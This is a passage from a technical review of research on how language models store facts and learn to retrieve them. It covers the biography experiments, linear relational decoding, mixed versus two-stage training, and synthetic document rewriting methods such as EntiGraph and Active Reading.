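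*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites of activity as earlier work in every language model it tested: the early layers at the name and the middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. In three LLaVA models, which are language models with image input added, only the later site was active when a picture replaced the name, even though the underlying language models used both sites for text. Apparently, a model can link a written name to a fact but be unable to use that link in the same way when given a photograph.

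Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the first step in newer models. They stopped updating the hidden states at the name after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered correctly. On average, a Llama model with eight billion weights needed to process the name only up to about layer 5 of 32, and a Qwen model of the same size only up to about layer 8 of 36.

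However, no single layer held the fact. Several layers, often not adjacent, had to process the name, and for more than 80 percent of facts the researchers found a second, deeper set of layers that could do the same job. It's unclear whether the models ever use these backup layers in normal operation. Calling a fact "tied to the name" therefore means that the name brings it up, not that it sits in one place in the weights.

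### Facts a model can recall without a simple readout

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a fact was extractable if a linear classifier could read it from the name. The match is looser in models trained on web text. In 2023, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear formula per relation could replace the whole computation between the subject and the answer:

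o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, o is the final hidden state from which the model produces its answer, and β is a scaling factor. They calculated W and b by measuring how small changes in s change o as the model processes eight examples. Because they didn't train W and b on a list of answers, there was little chance for the facts to be encoded in the formula itself.

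The formula reproduced GPT-J's answers for most subjects in 48 percent of the 47 relations tested. It worked for the instrument a musician plays but failed for the chief executives of companies. No linear method tested matched the model's answers on that relation more than 6 percent of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. A model can therefore recall facts that can't be extracted from the name with this kind of formula. Allen-Zhu and Li's classifiers had a much easier task, with 50,000 training examples and at most 300 possible answers.

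Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer an explanation for why the linear formula works better for some relations than others. They studied an Olmo 3 model with seven billion weights, where the formula agreed with the model on 87.5 percent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers. They built a readout of what the model was ready to produce after a neutral prompt such as "France is known for", without using information about any particular relation. The formula tended to work better for relations where this readout ranked the model's answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations, where 1 would mean that both measures put the relations in the same order.

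A fact may be linearly readable mainly because it is prominent in what the model associates with the subject. Some exceptions are due to the scoring. The formula did well on people's universities partly because only the first token of the answer was scored, and the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. Allen-Zhu and Li's first-token figures for universities have the same weakness, since always guessing the most common first token is right 37 percent of the time.

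### Active and inert facts

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, argue that how readable a fact is matters for further learning, even if the model can already recall the fact. They call a fact active if the model can build on it when it learns something new, and inert if the model can recall the fact but not build on it in a given task.

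Mehri and Schütze tested this by hiding a relation that models already store, the continent each place is in, behind arbitrary labels. They assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned the models on statements about emblems in an invented novel, where the emblem of Paris, for example, shows a crab. The fine-tuning data never mentioned continents or the rule. Finally, they tested the models on places left out of fine-tuning. A model that answers "crab" for Munich must have used something it already stored about Munich, because the fine-tuning data never gave Munich's emblem.

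They repeated this with 70 relations in 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, testing it only on subjects it hadn't been trained on. In every model, relations that were more readable before fine-tuning generalized better after it, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. Every model learned its training labels perfectly, so poor results on the other subjects can't be due to too little training.

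Mehri and Schütze also considered simpler explanations for why a relation might generalize well: the model recalls it accurately, it has few possible answers, it has many training subjects, or its subjects are common in web text. When they controlled for all four together, the correlations with readability were still 0.70 to 0.82. Accuracy on the original relation was a weaker predictor. Its correlations were 0.63 to 0.74, or 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for readability. They call this accuracy "recall", but the model only has to rank the right continent above the other continents, which is closer to recognition.

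The mistakes fit the same pattern. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, and "zebra" is the label for Asia, Mehri and Schütze could check whether the classifier also ranked Asia highly for Munich. The wrong answer was among the classifier's top three in 21.5 percent of about 37,600 errors, compared with 8.8 percent when they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. It was among the original model's own top three in 11.5 percent of errors, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. This evidence is useful because it concerns individual subjects rather than whole relations, but it leaves most of the errors unexplained.

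The design also leaves out many relations, because each answer needs at least five subjects so that the model can learn a label from some of them and apply it to others. This excludes relations in which nearly every subject has its own answer, such as companies and their chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues found these relations the hardest to read.

### What the correlation leaves open

Nobody assigned relations to be readable or unreadable, so something else may make a relation both easy to read and easy to build on. One possibility is how often the subject and the answer appear together in the training text. Rohweder and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear formulas were more accurate for pairs that often occur together. Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the subjects appear, but not for how often they appear with the answers. Another possibility is how prominent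 the answer is among the things a model associates with the subject, though this may be much the same as readability.

The two measurements are also quite similar. The classifier learns from some subjects which ones belong together and is tested on others, and the fine-tuned model must do the same with animal names. We should therefore expect some agreement, even though fine-tuning changes all the model's weights and training the classifier changes none. The same applies to the match between Allen-Zhu and Li's query-based probe and their question accuracies.

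In an experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the people and facts the same and changed only how varied the text was. More varied text made the facts more readable from the name and the model more accurate on questions. This doesn't prove that the model answers better because the facts have become readable.

Hernandez and colleagues provide the best evidence that models use this information. They ran their formula backwards to calculate how to change the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the formula would give "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then let the model continue from the altered state. For many relations, such edits changed the model's answer about as reliably as inserting the hidden state of another subject, such as a guitarist. The hidden state at the name therefore affects what a model answers. To find out whether it also affects what a model can learn next, researchers would have to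 vary how readable the same relation is before fine-tuning and keep everything else the same, which Mehri and Schütze did not do.

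## Why questions help when mixed with the text and fail when added later

Mixed training and two-stage training use the same biographies and practice questions, but Allen-Zhu and Li's model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about held-out people after mixed training and 9.7 percent after two-stage training. The practice questions never mention the held-out people, so the questions must affect how the model stores those people's biographies. Apparently the questions have this effect only while the model is still learning the biographies.

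### The order of learning in mixed training

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy during mixed training, separately for the people with practice questions and the held-out people. The model learned in this order:

1. It quickly learned to answer the practice questions.
2. It learned to predict the facts in the biographies of the same people.
3. After a delay, it learned to predict the facts in the held-out people's biographies.
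4. It began to answer questions about the held-out people.

For half of the people, the model learned the facts from questions before it learned them from biographies. A question contains only a name and the kind of fact it asks for, so the model couldn't use a birth date and birth city to predict the employer. By the time it learned the biographies, it could already retrieve facts from names for 50,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li think that it then gradually aligned the biographies with what it had learned from the questions, and that this carried over to everyone else.

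Accuracy on held-out people rose with the share of questions in the training data, which fits this account. But questions made up most of the data in these runs, which may be why the model learned from them first. The order of learning also doesn't prove that each step made the next one possible.

### The same fact in a biography and in a question

Zhang and colleagues looked inside their Llama, Pythia and Qwen models to find out why mixed training had outperformed two-stage training by more than 38 percentage points. The models had stored the facts after either kind of training, correctly completing at least 88.7 percent of those in the biographies and answering at least 98.1 percent of the practice questions. The amount of training was also similar, with Llama processing about 321,000 examples in two-stage training and 338,000 in mixed training.

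A shorter version of the study by Zhang and colleagues breaks down Llama's accuracy on held-out people. The facts are listed here in the order in which every biography gave them:

| Fact | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |

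After two-stage training, accuracy falls as more facts come before the one in question. Random guessing among the eight possible blood types would score 12.5 percent, which may explain why blood type looks like an exception. Pythia shows the pattern much less clearly. It averaged 10.5 percent after two-stage training and got only 9.2 percent of birth dates right, so position can't be the whole explanation.

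Zhang and colleagues propose that a model recalls a fact when a question puts it in nearly the same internal state as the biography did. They took the hidden state just before the answer, once in the biography (h_b) and once after the question (h_q). In Llama they used layer 26 of 28. A hidden state also reflects things like formatting, so they kept only the part that matters for the answer, by projecting both states onto a smaller set of directions U. Representation consistency is the cosine of the angle between the two results:

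consistency = (h_q U · h_b U) / (‖h_q U‖ ‖h_b U‖)

A value of 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. On the job attribute, mixed training put 76 percent of people above the threshold that separated successful from failed recall, compared with 20 percent for two-stage training.

These shares are almost identical to Llama's accuracies on job questions, 74.5 and 19.1 percent. Some of the match comes from how Zhang and colleagues searched for the directions U. They favored ones along which the difference between the two states varied a lot where recall failed and little where it succeeded.

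Their other measure avoids this problem. They trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the question states of the people with practice questions, then applied it to both kinds of state for the held-out people. If A_b is its accuracy on biography states and A_q its accuracy on question states, the share of stored facts lost through inconsistency is

(A_b − A_q) / A_b

For example, if the classifier could identify the job from 90 percent of biography states but only 18 percent of question states, the share lost would be 80 percent. In Llama, the share lost was high after two-stage training and low after mixed training for every attribute. Since the classifier is the same in both cases, the difference must come from the hidden states.

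The biography state has an advantage, though, because the model has just processed several other facts about the person. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues cut the biography down to the name and the opening of the job sentence, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". The classifier's accuracy on this short statement was within 10 points of its accuracy on the question. So after two-stage training, the job is hard to read even from an ordinary statement, mainly because the earlier facts are missing. The change from statement to question matters much less.

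A further test supports this. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the job from biographies with different parts removed. After mixed training, classifiers given only the name and the job sentence reached 81.6 percent of the accuracy they reached with all the preceding text. After two-stage training, they reached 47.8 percent. For both models, classifiers given the name without the job sentence did much worse. Mixed training on one biography per person therefore seems to link the job to the combination of the name and the kind of fact, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's varied biographies made every fact readable from the name alone.

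### From a joint loss to shared weights

Zhang and colleagues explain how mixed training makes the states alike by comparing what each method minimizes. Two-stage training minimizes the loss on biographies and then the loss on questions, while mixed training minimizes the sum of the two. In their account, the joint loss makes biographies and questions push the hidden states in the same direction, so the states for the same fact become alike and the model can recall a stored fact when asked about it.

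The researchers measured the push with gradient consistency. A gradient gives the direction of change in a hidden state that would alter the loss fastest. They computed one gradient from the biography and one from the question, projected both onto U and again took the cosine. For facts that Llama recalled correctly, the cosine stayed between about 0.8 and 1 throughout mixed training. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged sharply during the biography stage. They came closer when the questions began, but their cosine stayed below 0.7.

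It's not clear that the gradients are the cause here. Zhang and colleagues approximate the last layers as a softmax readout, and for such a readout the gradient is

∂L/∂h = Σ_v p(v | h) w_v − w_a

where w_v is the readout's weight vector for token v and a is the right answer. The biography and the question have the same right answer. If their hidden states are alike, the probabilities p are alike too, and so are the gradients. Similar gradients may therefore result from similar states. The measurements also concern the held-out people, whose questions never entered training, so no question gradient ever changed the weights on their behalf. Whatever aligned the two states for these people must have come from training on others.

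The account also predicts that some weights serve both tasks. For a sample of 20 people, Zhang and colleagues added up how strongly the biographies and the questions had each pushed on every weight, and called a weight shared if it ranked near the top for both. They then searched for the smallest set of trained weights that could restore nearly all of the model's recall. In Llama after mixed training, this set had about 5.1 million weights, of which 9.3 percent were shared. When they reset the shared weights to their values from before training and searched again, the best set they could find lost more than 59 percent of the model's performance.

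Mixed training produced about 470,000 shared weights in Llama, and two-stage training produced about 380,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute 58.2 percentage points of accuracy to these weights after mixed training and 27.6 after two-stage training. But the model had much less accuracy to lose after two-stage training, so the smaller figure doesn't show that its shared weights mattered less.

Some links in this chain have stronger evidence than others. The researchers chose how to train each model, so we can say that mixed training causes both better recall and more similar states. They also intervened by resetting the shared weights, which shows that recall depends on those weights. But they did not test whether making a two-stage model's states more similar improves its recall. The share of lost facts only compares two states that the model produced without intervention, although Zhang and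 colleagues describe it as causal evidence.

### Changing the hidden state directly

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did test such an intervention on simpler facts in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained a Pythia model with 410 million weights on the capitals of invented countries. They first trained one copy on 1,000 capitals in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and an instruction, and another copy on the same capitals only as statements. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals, using identical statements of the form "The capital of X is Y."

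Both copies completed that statement for more than 99 percent of the new countries. When given the list entry "- Capital of X:", which had appeared in neither stage, the copy trained on statements alone never produced the capital, while the other copy did so 97.7 percent of the time. These statements contain no other facts to use as cues, so the failure has a different cause from the one in the biographies. A model can link a fact to a name and still fail to produce it when the request doesn't resemble the sentence in which it learned the fact.

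Jang and colleagues then changed the hidden state just before the answer. In the copy trained on statements, they replaced the state after the list entry with the state after the ordinary statement, and accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. A random state of the same size had no such effect. Adding a single direction to the original state also worked, with 92.1 percent accuracy. The transplanted state might have contained the answer, but a direction derived from birth years, which can't contain the name of any capital, still gave 91.0 percent.

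They also made the change while the model was learning the new capitals from the usual statements, shifting its hidden state toward one that a different form of request produces. They stopped shifting it before the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after normal training. A model's hidden state while it learns a fact therefore affects which requests can later retrieve that fact. Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim about mixed training, but this experiment used a much smaller model and only one short sentence per fact.

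The practice helped even when its facts were false. When the earlier training paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on new capitals still averaged 68.1 percent over two forms of request, compared with 1.2 percent for statements alone. Earlier practice on currencies gave 94.4 percent. But accuracy reached only 16.5 and 22.7 percent on two test forms that shared no pair of neighboring tokens with any practice form.

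### When later fine-tuning does unlock other facts

In some experiments, fine-tuning on some subjects after pretraining is enough to make facts about other subjects available. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained a two-layer model on artificial sequences describing 256 subjects with eight attributes each. Every attribute came after its subject and a run of filler tokens, whose pattern depended on the type of attribute. An equivalent in real text would be "the Parthenon", then words typical of sentences about location, then "Greece".

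The test used lists without filler, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model has to infer from the first two pairs that it should name a country. Vasudeva and colleagues call this contextual recall. After pretraining, the model could recall attributes in the format it had already seen, but it scored almost zero on the lists. Fine-tuning on lists that covered half of the subjects taught it to complete lists ending with any subject from the other half. Fine-tuning on sequences with one to five filler tokens also worked, even though their format differed from that of the test lists.

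They explain this with a simpler, one-layer model whose weights they could work out by hand. One part of the model raises the scores of all attributes of the right type, such as every country. Another part lowers the scores of all attributes that don't belong to the subject, which leaves Greece for the Parthenon. For lists, fine-tuning has to change how the model identifies the type, since the filler is gone, but the weights that link the Parthenon to its attributes can stay the same. In the trained two-layer model, replacing part of the hidden state with an average from lists about another type shifted the answers toward that type, so the model uses a representation of the type.

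This two-stage training works, probably because the subject appears again before every attribute in these sequences and the attributes come in random order. Allen-Zhu and Li got the same benefit from repeating full names and shuffling sentences. Fine-tuning only has to teach the model to respond to a new way of asking for facts that it has already linked to their subjects. The hand-built model also needs every possible attribute value to occur during fine-tuning. That is realistic for countries, which many landmarks share, but not for facts such as telephone numbers.

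### Learning to use facts the model already has

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) seems at first to contradict the biography experiments, because putting the facts first was the order that worked. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt studied how a model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can then answer "Japanese" when asked which language people in John Doe's city speak. They distinguish three groups of components, which together they call extractive structures: those that process the prompt, those that store the new fact, and those that turn the stored fact into the answer. They hypothesize that a model develops these structures when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored, because it can then use the fact to predict the text.

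To test this, they invented a rule that assigned an animal to each city. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" was true, then "John Doe wug the tiger" was also true. They trained models of seven to nine billion weights on both kinds of sentence about 80 people, in different orders, and then taught them new "dax" sentences about other people. The models could work out the "wug" sentences for the new people if the original training had put the "dax" sentences first or mixed the two kinds together. They did much worse if the "wug" sentences had come first, even though they had learned all the training sentences.

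Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments test the model on people whose biographies it learned before it had practiced any questions, whereas Feng and colleagues test it on people it learned about after it had practiced using such facts. The sentences Feng and colleagues use also contain only the name and the city, so the model couldn't link the city to anything else about the person. The two results are compatible because practice can help with facts learned later, and it can also help with facts learned earlier if the model has stored them in a usable way.

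The hypothesis fits the learning order in mixed training less well, because Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned facts from the questions before it could predict the biographies. Perhaps a model can connect two forms of a fact whichever it learns first. Feng and colleagues also found a little generalization when the consequences came first, which their hypothesis doesn't explain.

They also have direct evidence that the ability to use facts is partly separate from the facts. They took the change in weights that occurred while a model learned the consequences and added it to another copy, which had learned different cities for the same people:

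W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

Here W_F and W_F′ are the weights after learning each set of facts, and W_F,Impl are the weights after also learning the consequences of the first set. The modified copy tended to give the consequences of its own facts, with an average of 1.13 wrong options ranked above the right one. The average was 9.13 before the change and 8.38 in a control that transferred training on the consequences alone.

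Where a model stores a fact also affects whether it can use it. When Feng and colleagues froze the first 24 of a model's 32 layers, the model still learned perfectly which city John Doe lived in, but it mostly failed to infer the language spoken there. Freezing the last eight layers instead did little harm to that inference. The model fit its training data in both cases, so the training loss didn't show whether it could use the fact.

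### How varied text can replace early questions

Both remedies make the model rely on a person's name during pretraining, because varied, shuffled biographies remove the other dependable clues and early questions never contain them. Once the model has linked the facts to the name, it needs only practice in answering questions, which it can get later and from questions about other people. This would also explain why making the biographies more varied adds little when questions are already mixed into pretraining.

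It is harder to explain why questions about some people change how the model stores facts about others. The same weights probably process everyone's name. Once the model has learned from questions about 50,000 people to get from a name to an employer, reusing that process to predict a new person's biography may be easier than building a separate link from the birth date and city to the employer. The celebrities' varied biographies could help in the same way. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

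Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, offer a mathematical account of the practice stage. In their simplified model, pretraining stores each fact through the phrases that express it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning connects the question format to these phrases. It doesn't have to include every fact, but it has to cover enough of the phrases. If it does, the error rate on the remaining facts is at most

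R · exp(−nK² / 2R²)

where n is the number of facts in fine-tuning, K is the number of phrases used for each of these facts during pretraining, and R is the number of phrases in use overall. More practice questions and more wordings per fact both reduce the error. A larger overall stock of phrases makes it worse, because fine-tuning then has more to cover. If nK is too small relative to R, the model may store facts that fine-tuning leaves inaccessible.

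Xu and Chen trained GPT-2 on films and directors, and accuracy on unseen facts rose with both n and K. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on questions about capitals. It answered 26.4 percent of unseen questions correctly when the training questions covered places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9 percent when they covered obscure ones. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of text about well-known places, though the two groups of places surely differ in other ways.

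The formula shows how much depends on whether the model links facts to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li's basic biographies used about 50 wordings for each kind of fact, with one wording per person, and the model trained on practice questions about 50,000 people. With R = 50, K = 1 and n = 50,000, the error should be at most about 0.2 percent, but the real model got about 90 percent of the answers wrong. This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes a much simpler model. But in Xu and Chen's artificial sentences, only the subject and the phrase distinguish one fact from another, so the model can't link the answer to a birth date or birth city instead of the name.

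## Teaching new documents to a model that already answers questions

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their two-stage models only on biographies before training them on questions. A company that wants a chatbot to learn its latest reports starts with a model already trained on much of the web, including many questions with answers. If two-stage training fails only because the small models had no earlier training on questions, it should work well for this company.

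Jiang, Sun and colleagues ran the first detailed test of this in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024). They used two versions of Llama-2, Meta's open model, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. Their documents came from Wikipedia's "2023" category, so most of the facts were too recent to be in the models' original training data. They kept the first section of each article and had a language model write roughly five questions on it. They used 256 film articles as the new documents and 1,720 other film articles, with their questions, for practice.

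### Near-perfect prediction and mediocre answers

Jiang and colleagues trained the models on the new articles until the perplexity was close to 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}))

At a perplexity of 1, the model gives every actual token a probability of 1, so it can recite the whole text. They then asked about the new films and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected one, apart from details such as punctuation:

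| Training | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| New articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions and their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Practice questions, then the same questions with their articles, then new articles | 48.1% | – |
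| None, but with the right article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

None of the practice questions were about the new films, so the gains over the first row reflect better extraction. The failure is much milder than in the biography experiments, but a model that can recite an article almost perfectly still gets most questions about it wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this the "perplexity curse".

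Some of the shortfall comes from strict scoring. Even with the article in the prompt, the smaller model scored only 72.2 percent, probably because many of its answers were worded slightly differently from the expected ones. If 72.2 percent is the realistic ceiling, two-stage training reached 42 percent of that ceiling and the best method reached 67 percent.

Training on practice questions after the articles raised the smaller Llama-2 model's score by only 2.7 points and the larger one's by 4.7. Both models could already answer questions, so the extra practice made little difference. For the same reason, a lack of practice can't explain why they missed so many answers.

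Accuracy rose as perplexity approached 1, and it usually kept rising with more passes over the text or larger training steps even after perplexity could fall no further. At that point, the loss on the text no longer tracked how well the model could use the facts. The extra training also made the models forget some of what they had known before.

*Internalizer* (2026) describes a newer method, a network that converts a document into a small set of additional weights for a language model. With only a three-word instruction in its prompt, the language model predicted the vast majority of the tokens in documents it had never seen, but it could not do this for documents longer than those used in training. This recitation is impressive, but the Llama-2 results show that a model can be much worse at answering questions about a document than at reciting it.

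### Questions before documents

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, pre-instruction-tuning, trains the model on questions and their articles first and on the new articles last. Learning to answer "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?" is meant to help the model store the editor's name in a more useful way when it is trained on an article about another film. In the *Oppenheimer* article, the sentence that names the editor begins "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" and doesn't mention the film, so the model has to connect her with a title that appeared much earlier.

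Practice questions without their articles helped the smaller model by only one point over training on the new articles, but helped the larger one by eight. Training on the questions and then on their articles worked somewhat better (32.5 percent for the smaller model and 54.6 percent for the larger), but accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to about 30 percent during training on the articles that contained the answers. Mixing the questions with their articles prevented this drop and produced most of the improvement.

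To test whether order mattered within the mixture, Jiang and colleagues showed the 7B model every question and article three times. In one pair of runs, they grouped all three repetitions. Accuracy was 38.2 percent when a film's questions came before its article and 27.2 percent when they came after it, no better than with no practice. In the other pair, the model went through the whole collection three times, and the gap was smaller, with 45.9 percent for questions first and 43.2 percent for articles first. A smaller gap is to be expected, because questions that follow an article in the first pass precede it in the second.

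They also tested some simpler explanations:

- The model might forget the new articles during question practice. Including those articles in the practice stage did not help (30.2 percent).
- It might benefit from practicing on similar articles, with or without questions. Reading the practice articles first, without any questions, gave 26.9 percent.
- Questions might merely mark which words are important. Giving the words that answer questions more weight in the training loss did not help either.

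Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found the opposite order better, but each of their facts was a single short sentence, whereas a film article contains many facts. Training on questions first may help more when the facts are harder to pick out of the text, though neither study tested this.

### How far the practice carries over

The practice films and the new films could share a general pattern, so Jiang and colleagues also had the models practice on Wikipedia articles about other subjects. Accuracy on the new films was then 36.9 percent for the smaller model and 55.2 percent for the larger one, compared with 23.6 and 42.8 percent after standard training with the same change of subject. Most of the advantage therefore doesn't depend on the practice questions being about films.

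They also taught the 7B model Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. The model scored 29.6 percent after ordinary training on the biographies, and 58.1 percent when it had first practiced on Wikipedia questions. On 93 questions that real users had typed into Google, the method scored 29.0 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for standard training. The gain is smaller and the sample is small, but real users' questions are less likely to resemble the ones a language model wrote for practice.

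Jiang and colleagues think their result is milder than the one with biographies because Llama-2's original training data contained both documents and questions, which gave it some skill at retrieving facts from its weights. This is plausible, and the weak effect of late question practice supports it. But the web-trained models of Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues showed a gap of more than 38 points between mixed and two-stage training, compared with 9 to 11 points for Llama-2. Their biographies always gave the facts in the same order, so the form of the text probably matters as much as the model's earlier training.

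### Articles compared with questions as training material

A year later, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, got an even lower score with a more capable model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They fine-tuned it on 259 full Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events in 2024. It correctly answered 11 percent of questions about facts such as the heat index recorded in a Philippine town on a particular day. The articles were longer, the questions relied heavily on numbers, and the researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, so the difference from Llama-2's 27.6 percent doesn't show that Gemini learns less well.

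To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models on facts about real and invented subjects. They varied the form of the text while keeping the amount of text per fact about the same. Question-answer pairs were among the best training material and articles among the worst. A model trained on question-answer pairs was better than one trained on articles even at completing a truncated article.

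The high scores on questions measure recall rather than extraction, because the training questions covered the same facts as the test. The article-completion result is stronger evidence of extraction, because the model had to use the fact in a form it had not practiced.

Zhao and colleagues found no simple explanation for why models learned less from articles than from question-answer pairs, but their examples suggest one. A text about the shrub *Ephedra khinganica* gives its altitude range, rainfall, stem length, seed count and about a dozen other figures in two paragraphs, and mostly refers to the plant as "it" or "its". A question-answer pair contains one fact and usually names the subject. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts, especially from articles. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the exact number wrong, for instance answering 912 donors instead of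 578.

### Rewriting the documents

Developers can also change the documents instead of the practice. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, wanted to go beyond paraphrases and generate text that would connect the contents of a document in new ways. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. A language model lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document.
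2. For pairs and triplets of these entities, it writes a new text about how they are related in the document.

A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so the method can produce far more distinct texts than repeated paraphrasing can. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of text. They then trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on that text.

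The researchers tested the model on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about these texts, without showing it the texts. EntiGraph raised its accuracy from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Training on the original texts slightly lowered accuracy, and training on paraphrases raised it much more slowly than EntiGraph did. GPT-4 scored 51.3 percent without the texts, so the smaller model must have learned something from the documents and not just from GPT-4's general knowledge. These questions only require the model to recognize the right answer among four options, so the scores are not comparable with the exact-match scores for Llama-2.

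Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a mathematical model in which knowledge is a network of entities. The original text states a share p of all possible links. At each step, EntiGraph picks two entities at random and, if a chain of stated links connects them, writes out the connection. After t steps the expected share of known links is roughly

p + C (1 − Σ_k μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

where C reflects how many pairs a chain can connect, and μ(k) is the proportion of pairs that the method fills in at rate a_k. The formula predicts fast growth, then slower growth, then a plateau, and it fits the measured accuracies well. But it assumes that the model knows every link the original text states. It describes how a model can learn what a document implies, and leaves open why a model that has memorized a stated fact can't answer a question about it.

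Lin and colleagues' Active Reading, in which a model invents its own ways to study each document, offers a better test of why some rewritten texts work. Lin and colleagues checked how often different kinds of text included the answers to 100 test questions. Generated questions included them most often, but Active Reading led to higher scores, so including more of the answers does not explain its advantage. The Active Reading texts shared fewer phrases with one another, which suggests that variety is the reason. Most of the tested facts appeared somewhere in the generated questions, so models trained on those questions may have practiced many of the facts in the test.

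### Mixing rewritten documents with questions

The most successful method of 2026 combines the two remedies. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights on equal amounts of generated questions and Active Reading texts, both written by a model with 70 billion weights. After 700 million tokens, it scored 67.0 percent on QuALITY, compared with roughly 65 percent when it used retrieval, where software searches the documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. With either kind of text alone, scores leveled off below the retrieval score.

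Having the larger model also rewrite each document with a particular question in mind increased the relative advantage over retrieval to 4.4 percent. The full method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. But Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model needs about 100 times as many tokens as the original documents contain, and a 1.7-billion-weight model needs about 800 times as many.

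Han and colleagues found that generated questions worked better than Active Reading when the same small model wrote both, which contradicts Lin and colleagues. Han and colleagues suspect that their answers made the difference. These included a short explanation, and accuracy was poor without it. "Training on questions" can therefore mean training on bare answers or on explained ones, and a bare answer may be a rather inefficient way to teach a fact.

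Han and colleagues also mixed the rewritten stories with unrelated questions about medical records. This worked better than the stories alone, but questions about the stories worked best. They conclude that questions teach both a general way of recalling facts and some of the facts, much as Jiang and colleagues found using practice questions on other subjects. However, Han and colleagues counted only tokens about the stories in their comparison, so the model with medical questions had more training in total.

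The exact method of generating text may matter less than the text's variety and amount. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only seven fixed instructions, which ask a model to write texts such as a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. In their tests, this matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading at the same number of tokens. With a Qwen model and 200 Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose from 58.2 percent with 5 new texts per passage to 70.7 percent with 27. Methods that train the writing model through trial and error did well with little text, but their output became repetitive as they produced more.

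Models can get some of the benefit without rewritten documents. In *KItCAT* (2026), researchers hid or replaced random tokens in the documents during training and had the model predict the original text. The two simplest versions together got the best results on three of four document collections, and the method also improved training on rewritten text. The researchers think the method keeps the model from relying on accidental patterns. This fits the biography experiments, since a model can't rely on a birth date to predict an employer if the date is often missing or wrong.

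Generating questions about each new document also seems to be useful but not essential for a model that already has enough experience of answering questions. *DKL* (2026) starts from models that already follow instructions. A version trained only on the documents answered more questions than both rival methods, one of which depends on large amounts of generated questions.

### More documents make each one harder to learn

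Most of these experiments use a few hundred documents, and accuracy falls as the collection grows. Zhao and colleagues increased the number of facts from 20 to 4,000 and scaled the training material in proportion, but accuracy still fell steadily. Lin and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they added other Wikipedia articles to the ones their test questions were about. It was substantially lower with sixteen times as many articles, which was still less than 2 percent of Wikipedia.

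The model's mistakes were often close. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year. It had evidently learned something from the document, but not who won in which year.

Lin and colleagues largely solved the problem by making the training steps 30 times larger and adding much more ordinary pretraining text. In one series of runs, they kept the number of steps on the relevant articles constant while reducing those articles' share of the training data from 80 to 2.5 percent. Accuracy first fell and then recovered. They don't know why unrelated text helps a model learn particular facts. The extra text may restore abilities that the larger steps had damaged, or it may make the weights easier to change.

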